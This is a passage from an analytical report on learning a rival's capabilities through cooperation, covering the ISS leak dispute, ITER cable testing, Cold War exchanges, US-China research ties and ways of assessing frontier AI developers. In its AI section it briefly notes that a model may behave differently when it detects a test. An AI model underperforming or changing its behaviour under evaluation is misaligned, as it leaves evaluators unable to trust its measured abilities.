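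NASA astronauts had lived beside the hole for months, but the agency still did not get an official Russian explanation for it. Russia had been much more open about the failed launch, perhaps because it needed NASA to keep flying on its rockets and because a damaged sensor embarrassed only an assembly team. The hole may have embarrassed somebody more important, or Roscosmos may not have known what caused it.

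### The leak in Zvezda

A longer dispute concerns a short tunnel at the back of Zvezda, known as the PrK, which leads to a port for Russian Progress cargo ships. The tunnel began leaking in September 2019. In October 2020 cosmonauts found a crack about four centimetres long and patched it, Kommersant reports, but air continued to escape. The leak got worse in early 2024, and that year NASA's station managers raised its risk rating to their highest level.

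By then the two agencies had very different theories about the leaks. SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S., Russia Disagree on Causes, Risks of Leaks on ISS* describes a joint safety commission meeting in Moscow in September 2024. The Russians thought tiny vibrations had probably fatigued the metal, and that continued operation was safe. The Americans suspected a combination of causes, including pressure, stresses left in the metal and the properties of the material, and feared the tunnel could fail catastrophically. Bob Cabana, who led the American side, said the Russians couldn't prove "to our satisfaction" that continued operation was safe, and the Americans couldn't prove to the Russians that it wasn't.

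Cabana called it an engineering problem that good engineers should be able to solve, and the commission recommended bringing in outside experts. In the meantime, the crew closed the hatch between the Russian and US segments whenever the cosmonauts opened the tunnel.

ISS Tracker's *ISS module cracking still unresolved despite stopping air leaks* reports that by April 2026 the technical teams had converged on two possible causes of the cracks: fatigue from pump vibrations or environmentally assisted cracking. A month earlier, NASA had told Congress that the leaks had stopped. But the agencies still disagreed about how dangerous the cracks were.

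In the first week of June, Roscosmos noticed that the tunnel was again losing air, at a rate of about two pounds (0.9 kilograms) a day. On 5 June it decided to cut away a bracket to inspect one suspected leak site. NASA thought the cutting might endanger the structure and sent five of the seven people on board to shelter in a docked SpaceX capsule. SpacePolicyOnline's *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter Due to Russian Segment* notes that one of the five was a Russian cosmonaut, whom Roscosmos did not mention in its announcement. Two other cosmonauts stayed to do the repair, but Roscosmos called it off to take more measurements.

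The station holds roughly 1.2 tonnes of air and was losing less than a tenth of one per cent of it a day, which was not itself an emergency. The danger was that a crack might suddenly grow, a small risk that an outside expert discussed with Billings (2026) in *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station because of air leaks*. Both agencies could measure the leak, but they disagreed about a rare event that nobody had seen and about how much risk to accept in the meantime.

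In August the Russian technology site iXBT.com reported, with confirmation from NASA, that the leak had finally stopped, but that did not last either. By late October the space journalist Anatoly Zak's *Progress MS-36 first to avoid unload through Zvezda* reported that the partners had decided to keep the tunnel permanently closed because they could not stop the leak. Cargo ships would unload at another port and then move to the back of Zvezda, where their engines line up with the station's main axis and can raise its orbit.

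Roscosmos's head, Dmitry Bakanov, told reporters on 29 October that "we are not mothballing anything". The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. Bakanov's deputy, Sergei Krikalev, said that the tunnel was at 200–250 millimetres of mercury, about 30% of normal air pressure, and that ships docked there could still refuel the station and correct its orbit. However, crews can no longer pass through it to reach the cargo. On 26 November, Progress MS-36 docked at the Rassvet module instead (Wicho, 2026, *La cápsula de carga Progress MS-36 se convierte en la primera*).

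NASA and Roscosmos have worked on the same cracks for seven years without agreeing on the danger. They have plenty of data, but they can't easily bring the tunnel back to a laboratory and cut it up. Each agency also has an interest in its own answer, since Roscosmos supplied the module and uses the port, while NASA is responsible for astronauts who would have to flee if the tunnel failed. Still, the partnership has given NASA detailed knowledge of a Russian weakness. The public has had less information, and Zak writes that from about June, Roscosmos largely stopped giving timely updates on most of its launch preparations.

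### ITER's superconducting cables

ITER's members supply about 90% of the machine in kind, as components rather than money. This lets each member's industry learn to build parts of a fusion reactor, but it makes the project harder to manage. Arnaud Devred, who led ITER's work on superconductors, and his colleagues describe the biggest test of this system in *Challenges and status of ITER conductor production* (2014).

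ITER is a tokamak, like the Soviet T-3 that British physicists measured in 1969. The coils that produce its strongest magnetic fields contain about 600 tonnes of niobium-tin, a brittle superconductor. China, the European Union, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States all made cable for the 18 large coils around the plasma. All six had to use the same layout, with 900 superconducting and 522 copper strands twisted together in a steel tube, but each had its own suppliers. The Russian strand came from a plant that also makes parts for nuclear fuel. The Chinese supplier, Western Superconducting Technologies in Xi'an, also makes titanium alloys for aircraft.

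Members sent samples to SULTAN, a test facility in Villigen, Switzerland. Technicians there put two straight lengths of cable side by side in a strong magnetic field, passed 68,000 amperes through them, and slowly warmed them up. A superconductor carries current without resistance only below a certain temperature, which depends on the current and the field. Near that limit a small voltage appears along the cable, roughly following

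E = E₀ (*I* / *I*c(*T*))ⁿ

where E is the voltage per metre, E₀ is 10 microvolts per metre and *I* is the current. *I*c(*T*) is the critical current, which falls as the temperature *T* rises, and the exponent *n* describes how sharply the voltage appears. The "current-sharing temperature" is the temperature at which *I*c has fallen to *I*, so that E reaches 10 microvolts per metre. Cable for the large coils had to have a current-sharing temperature of at least 5.7 kelvins, about 0.7 above the warmest that it should get in the machine.

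The cable also had to pass after the current had been switched on and off 1,000 times. At 68,000 amperes in a field of nearly 11 teslas, the magnetic force on each metre of cable is about 730 kilonewtons, the weight of some 75 tonnes. This force bends the strands and can crack them, so a cable could be excellent when new and get worse with each use. Visitors to a factory could not have seen this.

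Early samples did worse than designers had expected from tests of single strands. ITER changed the design in 2007, packing the strands more tightly and twisting them over longer distances. All six members eventually qualified. They also had to send samples from regular production, so a country could not pass by making one unusually good sample.

The central solenoid, the tall magnet in the middle of the machine, caused a worse scare. Its current rises and falls with every pulse, so its cable has to survive tens of thousands of cycles. Japan was responsible for the cable, and in tests in 2010 and 2011, the current-sharing temperature of its first samples kept falling with repeated cycling, with no sign of levelling off. The partners tried different strands and ways of twisting them. A much tighter twist solved the problem, with the smallest bundles making a full turn about every 20 millimetres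 instead of every 45. The new samples hardly deteriorated over thousands of cycles, and ITER adopted the design.

This comparison of rival industries was about as fair as any government could hope for, because a neutral laboratory used the same measure on everyone's cable and the partners shared the results. It showed that Russian and Chinese factories could mass-produce a difficult material to an international standard, and that Japan, a world leader in the field, could run into trouble. But factories had little reason to send cable much better than ITER's standard required, so the results are a lower bound on what each country could make.

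Defects in other parts were found during assembly. In 2022 ITER reported that the edges of some large steel sections of its vacuum vessel did not match well enough for welding, and that pipes on its heat shields had corroded and cracked. South Korea, widely considered a strong industrial power, had supplied the affected parts. The repairs contributed to a long delay. Under the schedule ITER's management presented in 2024, research operations begin in 2034, nine years after the previous target date for first plasma, and fusion with deuterium and tritium begins in 2039.

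Russia and China have remained members of ITER. Russia kept delivering components after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, including a ring-shaped magnet nine metres across that left St Petersburg that November. Chinese companies have helped assemble the reactor. These contacts have outlasted most others partly because a member that stopped delivering would delay the project for everyone, including itself.

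### From civil machines to military estimates

Civil results are most useful for estimating military capabilities when the same people or factories do both kinds of work under similar demands. The station partly met this condition in the 1990s, because the Russian companies that built its modules had also built missiles. Late deliveries and unpaid wages at these companies therefore suggested trouble in missile production too. American engineers could also judge the quality of the companies' welding and electronics.

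Performance in a civilian project is harder to generalize to weapons. The Soyuz rocket descends from the first Soviet intercontinental missile, but it burns liquid oxygen, which crews have to load shortly before launch. Russia's modern missiles use solid fuel or liquids that can stay in the tanks for years. Even a perfect record of Soyuz launches would be little evidence of how accurate those missiles are. ITER's cables have even less in common with weapons. Russia also makes gyrotrons for ITER. These powerful microwave tubes are related to some that engineers have used in radar, so a specialist might learn a little more from them.

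Commercial deals after the Cold War sometimes revealed more than the joint flights had. In 1995, American engineers in California tested engines that Soviet designers had built for a later version of the N1 and then stored for about two decades. The engines ran on hot, oxygen-rich gas, which many Western engineers had thought would destroy the metal, but the test confirmed that they worked. The Soviets had this skill throughout Apollo–Soyuz, but the joint flight did not require them to mention it.

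A more serious failure of warning came on 15 November 2021, when Russia destroyed one of its old satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. The station's crew, including two Russians, had to shelter in their capsules. Bill Nelson, then NASA's head, said his Russian counterparts had probably not known about the test in advance. If so, better relations between the agencies would not have helped. NASA had learned a lot about Russian spacecraft from 23 years of running the station with Russia, but that work gave it no warning of a weapon that endangered the station.

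### China's separate station

NASA has had no comparable view of Chinese spacecraft. Since April 2011 Congress has included the Wolf Amendment in the laws that fund the agency. It bars NASA from spending its money on bilateral work with the Chinese government or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress authorises the work or NASA first certifies that it will not transfer sensitive technology or involve officials responsible for human rights abuses. The restriction does not cover multilateral projects, and a different part of the US government handles its role in ITER.

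China launched the first module of its own station, Tiangong, in April 2021 and completed the basic three-module station in late 2022. It had approved a plan leading to a space station in 1992 and was not a member of the international one before 2011, so the claim sometimes made by critics of the amendment, that it drove China to build Tiangong, is doubtful. The amendment did make it much harder for the two countries to work together later.

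Its supporters have two good arguments. First, the Chinese military has run much of the country's human spaceflight programme, so NASA would have had difficulty finding purely civilian partners. Second, American help after an earlier launch failure may have taught China too much. In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed seconds after launch. Engineers from Loral, the satellite's maker, and other Western companies reviewed the Chinese investigation and questioned whether it had found the right fault in the guidance system. A congressional committee later concluded that such advice could help China build more reliable missiles. Loral paid a $14 million fine without admitting wrongdoing.

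The Americans also learned from that review where the Chinese investigators had gone wrong. The episode therefore raises the question of which side gained more, and in 1996 that was probably China. It is less clear that China would gain more today. It has already shown that it can build and run a station, so it has less to learn from NASA about the basics, and the United States might have more to learn in return.

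Even without joint work, the United States knows a lot about Tiangong. China announces its launches, other countries can track its ships, and anyone can see that crews have lived there continuously since June 2022. Outsiders know much less about defects that never became public and about how Chinese engineers decide what is safe. In November 2025 China delayed the return of three astronauts after finding small cracks in a window of their Shenzhou-20 capsule. It blamed space debris, brought the astronauts home in another ship and launched a replacement capsule for the crew still on board. The response seems to have been competent, but NASA had no engineers in the discussions and could not examine the data as it has for the leak in Zvezda.

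The experience with Russia suggests that American astronauts on Tiangong would have learned a lot about such problems and little about Chinese weapons. People who care mainly about military surprise can reasonably think they have lost little because of the amendment. It does more harm to safety, because both countries have people in orbit and neither wants its ships to collide with the other's. NASA used the exception in early 2021 to exchange orbital data with China so that their spacecraft around Mars would not hit each other.

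There have also been a few exceptions in science. In 2023 NASA certified that researchers it funded could apply to study the lunar samples China's Chang'e-5 mission had brought back in 2020. In 2025 China agreed to lend some to Brown University and Stony Brook University. The samples were the youngest volcanic rocks anyone had brought back from the Moon, and the US collection had nothing like them.

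## Academic exchanges and what each side gives away

Most scientists who visited a rival country during the Cold War came as students, lecturers or members of delegations, and stayed for anything from a few days to a year. Few built anything with their hosts, though a visitor who spent a year at a laboratory bench came close to joint work. There were so many of these visits that US officials kept trying to work out which side gained more, and their answers changed several times.

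### Who travelled

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first exchange agreement on 27 January 1958. It covered ballet companies and films as well as science. According to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), Moscow gave priority to technical visits, and Washington often held these back until it got the cultural ones it wanted.

The two countries' academies of sciences made their own agreement in 1959. Their members visited for a few weeks at first, but by the late 1960s many stayed for up to a year. The programme reached 167 person-months a year in each direction in the mid-1970s, then shrank to 50 in the early 1980s after budget cuts in Washington.

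American universities ran a separate exchange of graduate students and young teachers, and they guarded their independence. Byrnes (1976) recalls in *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* that in 1957 their committee turned down highly competent applicants from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, because of RAND's ties to the government. In a 1963 poll, 69% of Americans approved of exchanging young scholars, but only 34% favoured exchanging scientists and engineers.

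The Americans mostly sent young humanities students to universities in Moscow and Leningrad, while the Soviets mostly sent experienced technical people, some from closed military institutes, to about a hundred American campuses. Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defense, complained about this in a letter to the journal *Science*, reproduced in the CIA's *Scientific Exchanges and U.S. National Security* (1982). According to Byrnes, fewer than twenty Americans taught in the Soviet Union for even one semester between 1958 and 1975.

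Soviet officials chose delegates for their usefulness. Coriden's *The Intelligence Hand in East-West Exchange Visits* describes a scientist who was summoned to Moscow, arrived without even a toothbrush, and learned that he was leaving for the United States the next morning. The American side relied on volunteers but bargained hard over where they could go. Soviet visitors could see American factories only if Americans could see Soviet ones. An early exchange on automation took US specialists to about 11 installations that none of them had seen since the Second World War.

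Soviet requests were also informative. Over a few months in 1962, Soviet officials and scientists tried to place two researchers at New York University's computing centre and another at the University of Illinois, send a student to a computer conference, add an IBM site to a delegation's tour, and get an economist into places that used computers for planning. According to McGrath's *The Scientific and Cultural Exchange*, the State Department refused, delayed or cut back all five requests. American officials treated the requests as a single Soviet effort to learn about computing, which gave them a good clue to a Soviet weakness without their having to show the Soviets any computers.

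### From traveller to analyst

After a Soviet farm delegation toured Iowa in 1955, the White House asked the CIA for all its intelligence from the visit. The reports came from the agency's Contact Division, which interviewed Americans who had dealt with foreigners. In February 1956 the government set up a committee to get more out of such visits. Its members came from the CIA, the State Department, the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission. According to the CIA's *Informal History*, the committee also advised the State Department on what each Soviet visitor might learn, while the FBI handled counter-intelligence.

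The system depended on scientists' willingness to talk. In 1962, Wylie attacked the exchanges in *Unfair Exchange*, an article in a classified CIA journal. It quotes a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who refused to tell a CIA officer about foreign research, although he would have answered the same questions from a colleague. *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982) found that American scientists often filed their trip reports late and sometimes didn't file them at all, even when a government contract required them. Soviet scientists had to report, and a good report may have helped them get permission to travel again. That presumably produced more reports, but it also gave travellers a reason to make their trips sound important.

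The CIA's *Third Semi-Annual Report of IAC Ad Hoc Committee on Exchanges* (1958) concluded that the United States had underestimated Soviet electronics in many respects and that contacts with Soviet specialists had given it a more realistic view. Visitors learned that Soviet factories built parts of civilian radios and televisions to military specifications, but also that some parts were contaminated and that factories did a poor job of testing how long components would last. One contact gave the first indication that Soviet satellites would transmit at 20 to 40 megahertz, as Sputnik did in October 1957.

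By 1985 the White House science office could compare Soviet and American science field by field. It rated the Soviets comparable in mathematics, materials science, fluid dynamics and laser physics. In high-energy physics and oceanology their theory was comparable but their experiments were weaker, and they were behind in computer science. Exchanges were well suited to this kind of judgement because specialists could talk to their counterparts and see their laboratories.

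The same comparison rated Soviet molecular biology as weaker but probably improving. The rating may have been fair for the open science, but it was no guide to the secret work on biological weapons.

Exchanges could not settle the main questions about missiles either. Smith explains in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology* that the United States relied mainly on satellites and other technical sensors for these, because the Soviet Union tightly restricted movement and foreign contacts. Even with more data, analysts were arguing in 1964 about how capable Soviet long-range missiles were and how many sites had them. Deutch and colleagues mention "significant intelligence reporting" on Soviet military technology from Americans on scientific exchanges, but their unclassified memorandum gives no examples.

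### Keeping score

The US government's exchanges committee weighed what American intelligence gained from each exchange against what the Soviets gained in intelligence and technology. By February 1958 it had 12 exchanges to judge, nine with the Soviet Union and three with Poland. It judged that the United States had probably come out ahead in four and behind in five, with two about even and one still unclear. Yet it reported a "moderate net advantage" to the United States. It presumably gave more weight to Soviet electronics than to the Polish visits, where it thought the Americans had seen everything they wanted but had little need for the information.

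The committee could list what Americans had brought home, but it mostly had to guess what the Soviets had learned, which could easily have made the balance look too favourable to the United States. By the early 1960s, its successor thought the Soviets might have made a slight net gain in science, except in atomic energy, where the Americans had negotiated carefully and gained more.

A simple formula shows what such a judgement depends on:

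net gain = *s*₁*L*₁ − *s*₂*L*₂

For the United States, *L*₁ is the value of what it learns, and *L*₂ is the harm the rival could do with what the rival learns. The shares *s*₁ and *s*₂ are how much of this knowledge each side can use before it would have discovered it anyway. The side that is behind usually has more to learn, so *L*₂ tends to be large in fields where the United States leads. In earthquake warning, *L*₂ is close to zero because a rival's better forecasts don't harm anyone.

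Wylie's main example was Yuri Popov, a laser physicist from Moscow's Lebedev Institute. Popov toured American universities in early 1962, when American magazines were predicting laser weapons. He told his hosts that he was fascinated by an American laser that could burn through six razor blades, which his institute's ruby laser apparently could not do. He also wanted to buy American ruby crystals because they were better than Soviet ones. Wylie thought the visit had obviously harmed the United States.

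Suppose Popov learned six points' worth of information and Soviet industry could use half of it. Suppose also that his hosts learned two points' worth, mainly that Soviet ruby lasers were behind, and the United States could use 80% of that. The United States would then have a net loss of 1.4 points (0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1.4).

But Popov was also one of the first people to propose making lasers from semiconductors, and American laboratories built the first working ones that autumn. If his hosts had learned another three points' worth from him about semiconductors, the United States would have gained overall: 0.8 × 5 − 0.5 × 6 = +1. It would still have lost if the hosts' reports had reached so few people that the country could use only half of what they learned, or if Soviet industry could have used 90% of what Popov took home.

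These scores are invented, and one host found Popov "difficult to draw out". Still, Wylie judged the visit by the subject in which the Americans were ahead. He had a stronger case when he complained that people who called such visits a net gain for US intelligence never gave detailed evidence for this.

### The Corson panel

By 1980 the United States was keeping Soviet-bloc scientists out of some technical conferences, and the Pentagon wanted tighter controls. The National Academies asked a panel under Dale Corson of Cornell University how much the Soviet military gained from open scientific communication, and whether controls would do more good than harm. The National Academy of Sciences published the panel's report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, in September 1982.

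Intelligence officials told the panel that Soviet and East European intelligence services had obtained about 70% of the militarily significant technology that the Soviet Union acquired. Most of the rest came from legal purchases and publications, and only "a small percentage" came through scientists and students. The Soviet bloc had acquired hundreds of pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, legally and illegally.

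Six panel members with high security clearances examined the secret evidence. They learned of Soviet-bloc visitors who strayed from their agreed subjects or dodged travel restrictions, and of one or two who did clearly illegal intelligence work. But the panel saw no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a significant loss of technology critical to national security.

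This was weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The National Academy of Sciences panel acknowledged that the government had only recently begun studying the problem systematically, and to prove a leak, an analyst would have to trace an idea from an American campus to a particular Soviet weapon. Carlucci's letter had described a plausible case. In 1976–77 a Soviet visitor named S. A. Gubin studied fuel-air explosives under a professor who advised the US Navy on them, and then, according to Carlucci, went home to develop such weapons. Gubin very likely learned something useful, but Carlucci did not show that any Soviet weapon improved as a result.

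The government's screening suggests that worrying cases were rare. Its exchanges committee formally reviewed about 7% of the programmes it screened and thought that a third of these posed significant problems, or about 2% of the total. But the share was much higher in some programmes. Carlucci wrote that each year officials recommended blocking or substantially changing the plans of at least half the Soviet nominees in the exchange of students and young teachers.

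The panel worried most about practical know-how, the kind of tacit knowledge that passed between laboratories in the sapphire experiments. Joint work is so revealing because scientists practice at the same bench for a long time, which also makes it the kind of exchange most likely to leak this know-how.

The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless a technology met four conditions:

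- It was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had direct military uses, or had both civil and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

For the few cases that met all four criteria, the panel suggested classifying the work if it would soon lead to military products. Otherwise, the government could bar citizens of certain countries from the project or ask for 60 days to comment on a manuscript. The panel called its general approach "security by accomplishment", meaning that the United States would do better to stay ahead than to hide its research.

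President Reagan went further in September 1985 with a directive, NSDD-189, which said that the products of fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work that scientists normally publish, should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If the government needed to control such research at universities and laboratories it funded, it should use classification. This left less room for the panel's middle category. The directive protected publication, but a visitor to a laboratory can also learn things that nobody would think to publish.

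### Chinese weapons laboratories and the Cox Report

The United States and China signed a science and technology agreement in January 1979, soon after establishing diplomatic relations. Contacts between their nuclear weapons scientists grew in the 1990s. Danny Stillman, the Los Alamos intelligence specialist who later warned about plutonium at Degelen Mountain, first toured Chinese weapons facilities in 1990 and returned repeatedly until 1999. He met the designers, saw the test base in Xinjiang and told US intelligence what he had learned.

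Stillman thought China had made most of its progress through its own work rather than by spying. But his visits were tours, and his hosts probably wanted Washington to respect their deterrent, so they had good reason to show him their best work and play down anything they had stolen. Stillman and Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, also wrote that China had tested a bomb for Pakistan in 1990, which neither country has confirmed.

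From the mid-1990s the three main US weapons laboratories also worked with Chinese nuclear scientists on protecting nuclear material, controlling exports and verifying a test ban. In 1998, at an institute near Beijing, they demonstrated ways to secure and account for nuclear material. This was closer to joint work than Stillman's tours had been, but it ended as accusations of Chinese espionage grew.

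In May 1999, a House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing classified information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on US long-range missiles. It said the theft had put China's design knowledge "on a par" with that of the United States. The committee thought China had also learned from open publications and extensive contact with American weapons scientists.

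Some of this had a solid basis. In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA a secret Chinese document containing classified details of the W-88, the most advanced American warhead. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent him, which makes his motives puzzling, but China still had the details. Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at Livermore and Los Alamos, also pleaded guilty in 1997 to giving Chinese scientists classified information about laser fusion during a scientific visit to China in 1985.

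The US intelligence agencies were more cautious in their April 1999 assessment than the committee was in its report. They agreed that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its work. But they did not know whether China had obtained any blueprints, and they could not separate the effect of spying from that of scientific contacts, publications and China's own research. They had seen no new Chinese weapon in service that resulted from the spying.

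That December several scholars published a critique through Stanford University. One was Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had been among the six members of the Corson panel to see the secret evidence. They argued that the committee had got important facts wrong and drawn conclusions its evidence did not support. Knowing a warhead's size and shape, for example, is far from enough to build it. A member of Cox's staff answered with a list of what he called 50 factual errors in the critique.

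*National security and scientific communication* (2000) noted that several official reports had criticised security at the weapons laboratories. Investigators looking for the source of the W-88 information focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, who spent nine months in jail. Prosecutors never charged him with spying for China, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret data.

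China had American secrets, but nobody showed publicly that it had copied an American warhead or that the joint work of the 1990s had leaked a warhead design. The document with details of the W-88 warhead dated from 1988, before the joint work began.

### What the United States loses by cutting ties

Civilian research with China grew much larger than the Soviet exchanges ever were. The number of papers with both American and Chinese authors peaked at about 55,000 in 2017 and fell to about 45,000 by 2022, according to the Quincy Institute. Over a decade, joint work on advanced wireless technology and some uses of neural networks fell by more than half, while joint research in parts of geophysics grew by over 40%.

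The 1979 agreement lapsed in August 2024, and the two governments signed a narrower version that December. The State Department said the new version covered only basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies. It also requires each side to give the other comparable access, share data and submit projects to government review.

The Quincy paper argues that cutting ties does little to slow China, whose science has kept improving as joint work declined. Americans, however, lose early knowledge of Chinese methods and people, partly because Chinese scientists are publishing more in Chinese-language journals. The paper maintains that collaboration often gives a better view of China's technical abilities than intelligence collection does. It supports this with general examples, such as materials research, but cites no specific surprise that scientists had anticipated through joint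 work.

The security case against joint work starts with who benefits on the Chinese side. In 2024 the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party counted nearly 9,000 papers, published over about a decade, that had Chinese co-authors and funding from the Pentagon or US intelligence agencies. More than 2,000 of them had co-authors from China's defence research and industrial base. The count shows that American defence money was supporting work with people who also served the Chinese military, though it does not show that any weapon improved. That support would be difficult to justify merely as a way of monitoring them.

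A more serious objection is that China puts new technology to use much faster than the Soviet Union did. The Corson panel was reassured partly because Soviet weapons designers were conservative and secrecy kept useful ideas from reaching them. Carlucci, who wanted tighter controls, agreed that the Soviets were weak at putting technology into production. The Quincy paper itself emphasises that China is very good at this. In the formula above, *s*₂ is therefore much higher for China, and the record of harmless exchanges with the Soviets is a poor guide to exchanges with China.

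But *L*₁ has also grown. China now leads in some fields, so Americans have more to learn there and less to give away. An exchange on making batteries would probably benefit the United States today, although it might have been a loss twenty years ago.

The case for joint work as a way to see a rival's capabilities is weakest in the fields where Washington most fears surprise. The Quincy paper would itself prohibit joint work in areas such as hypersonic weapons and the most advanced chipmaking, and encourage it in seismology and much of medicine. Those limits may be sensible, but a seismologist in Beijing is unlikely to hear about a new missile. Student exchange is also lopsided. In early 2024, only about 700 Americans were studying in China, while nearly 300,000 Chinese students were in the United States.

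### Whether officials believed the scientists

Scientists' knowledge often reached the US government. In the 1950s, their reports corrected its estimates of Soviet electronics. By 2001 the State Department was inviting academics from the exchanges to workshops on Russian science, because the government had moved most of its own analysts to other subjects. Officials were most easily convinced when a specialist brought home something others could examine, such as the equipment samples American radio engineers obtained in 1957.

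The two professions nevertheless distrusted each other. Byrnes writes that State Department officials almost inevitably saw university representatives as "ivory tower amateurs". Deutch and colleagues found that some intelligence officers were suspicious of Soviet visitors who spent a lot of time in the library, although most American researchers did the same. Officials who knew so little about research would have had trouble judging what a returning scientist told them.

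There is less evidence that officials ignored scientists for seeming too fond of their hosts. Long contact did not always make visitors sympathetic. According to Byrnes, many American scholars became more critical of the Soviet system because of how Soviet agencies treated them.

Policy seems to have mattered more. The Pentagon, which wanted money for its own anti-satellite work, stood by its estimate of the Sary Shagan laser despite the American visit. In 1982 Corson told the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, that there was no evidence of a large leak from universities. Corson said in *Panel Discounts Scientific Security Leaks* that Weinberger was "torn" because some of Weinberger's own staff were telling him the opposite.

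Stillman had an advantage over most travellers because he was an intelligence specialist and the agencies wanted his reports. But when he tried in 2000 to publish a book about his visits, the government withheld parts of it as classified, and a court upheld the decision in 2007. Officials with clearances could read what he had learned, but much of it was missing from the public debate over the Cox Report.

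## What access from inside reveals about frontier AI

Since 2025, competing AI companies have tested each other's models, and in 2026 some began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. These cases are the closest evidence of what scientists from a rival country might learn inside a frontier AI developer.

There are five main ways to find out what such a developer can do. Analysts can estimate its computing power from a distance, using satellite images, chip sales and company documents. Inspectors could check its chips and what they are running, although nobody has yet built a full system for this. Outside testers can give its models questions and tasks. Embedded assessors work inside the company with access close to an employee's. In joint research, outsiders and the company's own staff study a model together. The methods suit different kinds of capability, roughly as follows:

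| | Remote estimation | Inspection of compute | Testing from outside | Embedded assessors | Joint research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Good for large sites, poor for national totals | Best, at declared sites | Nothing | Whatever records the company shares | Only what the project uses |
| Tested performance | Published scores | Could confirm scores for declared models | Good lower bound | Better lower bound, with the company's own tools | Good for the model under study |
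| Researchers' know-how | Papers and released models | Very little | Indirect signs | Interviews, within limits | Probably best, for the people involved |
| State of training runs | Whether a building is running | Whether runs match declarations | Nothing about current runs | Good for the runs they may examine | Sometimes versions from partway through a run |
| Unreleased models | Leaks and hints | Might expose unexplained computing | Only models the company hands over | Good for models they see, weak for others | Weak |

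None of the methods can yet show that a developer has nothing better than the models it admits to having.

### How AI differs from warheads and reactors

An AI model is a set of files, so a visitor could carry a copy out of the building, which isn't possible with a warhead at a weapons plant. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a small portable drive. A connection of one gigabit per second could send it out of the building in a little over two hours.

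Ideas are even easier to carry. The Glasgow physicists had to work beside a Russian colleague to learn how to measure sapphire, but an AI researcher might explain an important training method in a few minutes. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for training its R1 model in January 2025, other groups reproduced parts of it on a small scale within weeks. A rival still needs skill and a lot of compute to use such an idea at the frontier. The United States and China have both, so each could probably use much of what it learned from the other.

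A model's performance also depends on the instructions and tools people give it and the number of attempts they allow. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Repeated attempts therefore make the model much more useful to anyone who can recognise the right answer. A model may also score below its ability because testers set it up badly or because it behaves differently when it detects a test.

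Results go out of date quickly too. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were also becoming harder to measure.

### The data centre at Horinger

Large data centres are the easiest part of a rival's AI effort to study without its consent. They take years to build, and they turn almost all of their electricity into heat that they have to get rid of. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI used this to estimate the computing capacity of a Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts it at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

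Epoch bought high-resolution satellite images of the site's three zones. All three contain nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the north zone have few cooling towers, so they are unlikely to house powerful AI chips. That left four finished buildings. The analysts used the type, size and number of their cooling units to estimate how much heat the buildings could shed, and therefore that their computers could use a total of 286 megawatts.

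They then looked for signs that the buildings were running, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and a coloured blur on the cooling fans. The blur appears because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and the fans turn in between. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a timeline of the site, also mentions cars parked outside one building. Epoch concluded that three buildings were running by August 2026 and expected the fourth to start by December.

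The images could not show which chips were inside. Epoch assumed that Huawei had filled about 76% of the available racks, the reported rate for the area. It inferred which chips were installed from estimates of Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months between sale and use. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the weaker 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an Nvidia H100, the usual standard for comparison, so the 910Cs are equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. The 910Bs bring the total to about 81,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power.

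Epoch's 90% confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If Epoch's figure for Colossus 2 is right, that is about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, so even the upper estimate is far below it.

Unlike a demonstration, the method also sets a rough upper limit. Huawei could leave racks empty to look weaker, but it could not run many more chips in these buildings than their cooling allows. Hecker's hosts at Yongbyon had installed 2,000 centrifuges without outsiders noticing, partly because a centrifuge hall needs far less power and cooling than these buildings do.

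An upper limit for Horinger does not set one for China as a whole. Epoch searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but national totals are much less certain. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. They counted more than 1,000 Chinese data centres of all kinds, with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States.

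Satellite images also cannot show whether chips are training a new model or serving customers. Outsiders have to look for that in company statements and leaks. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed his company's computing and Huawei's hardware in detail. The analysts checked some of his claims against technical papers and supply-chain data. They also asked whether another Chinese company, Meituan, could have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, as it claimed. Such checks can expose an impossible claim, but they can miss many false claims about things a company could have done.

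### Inspecting compute

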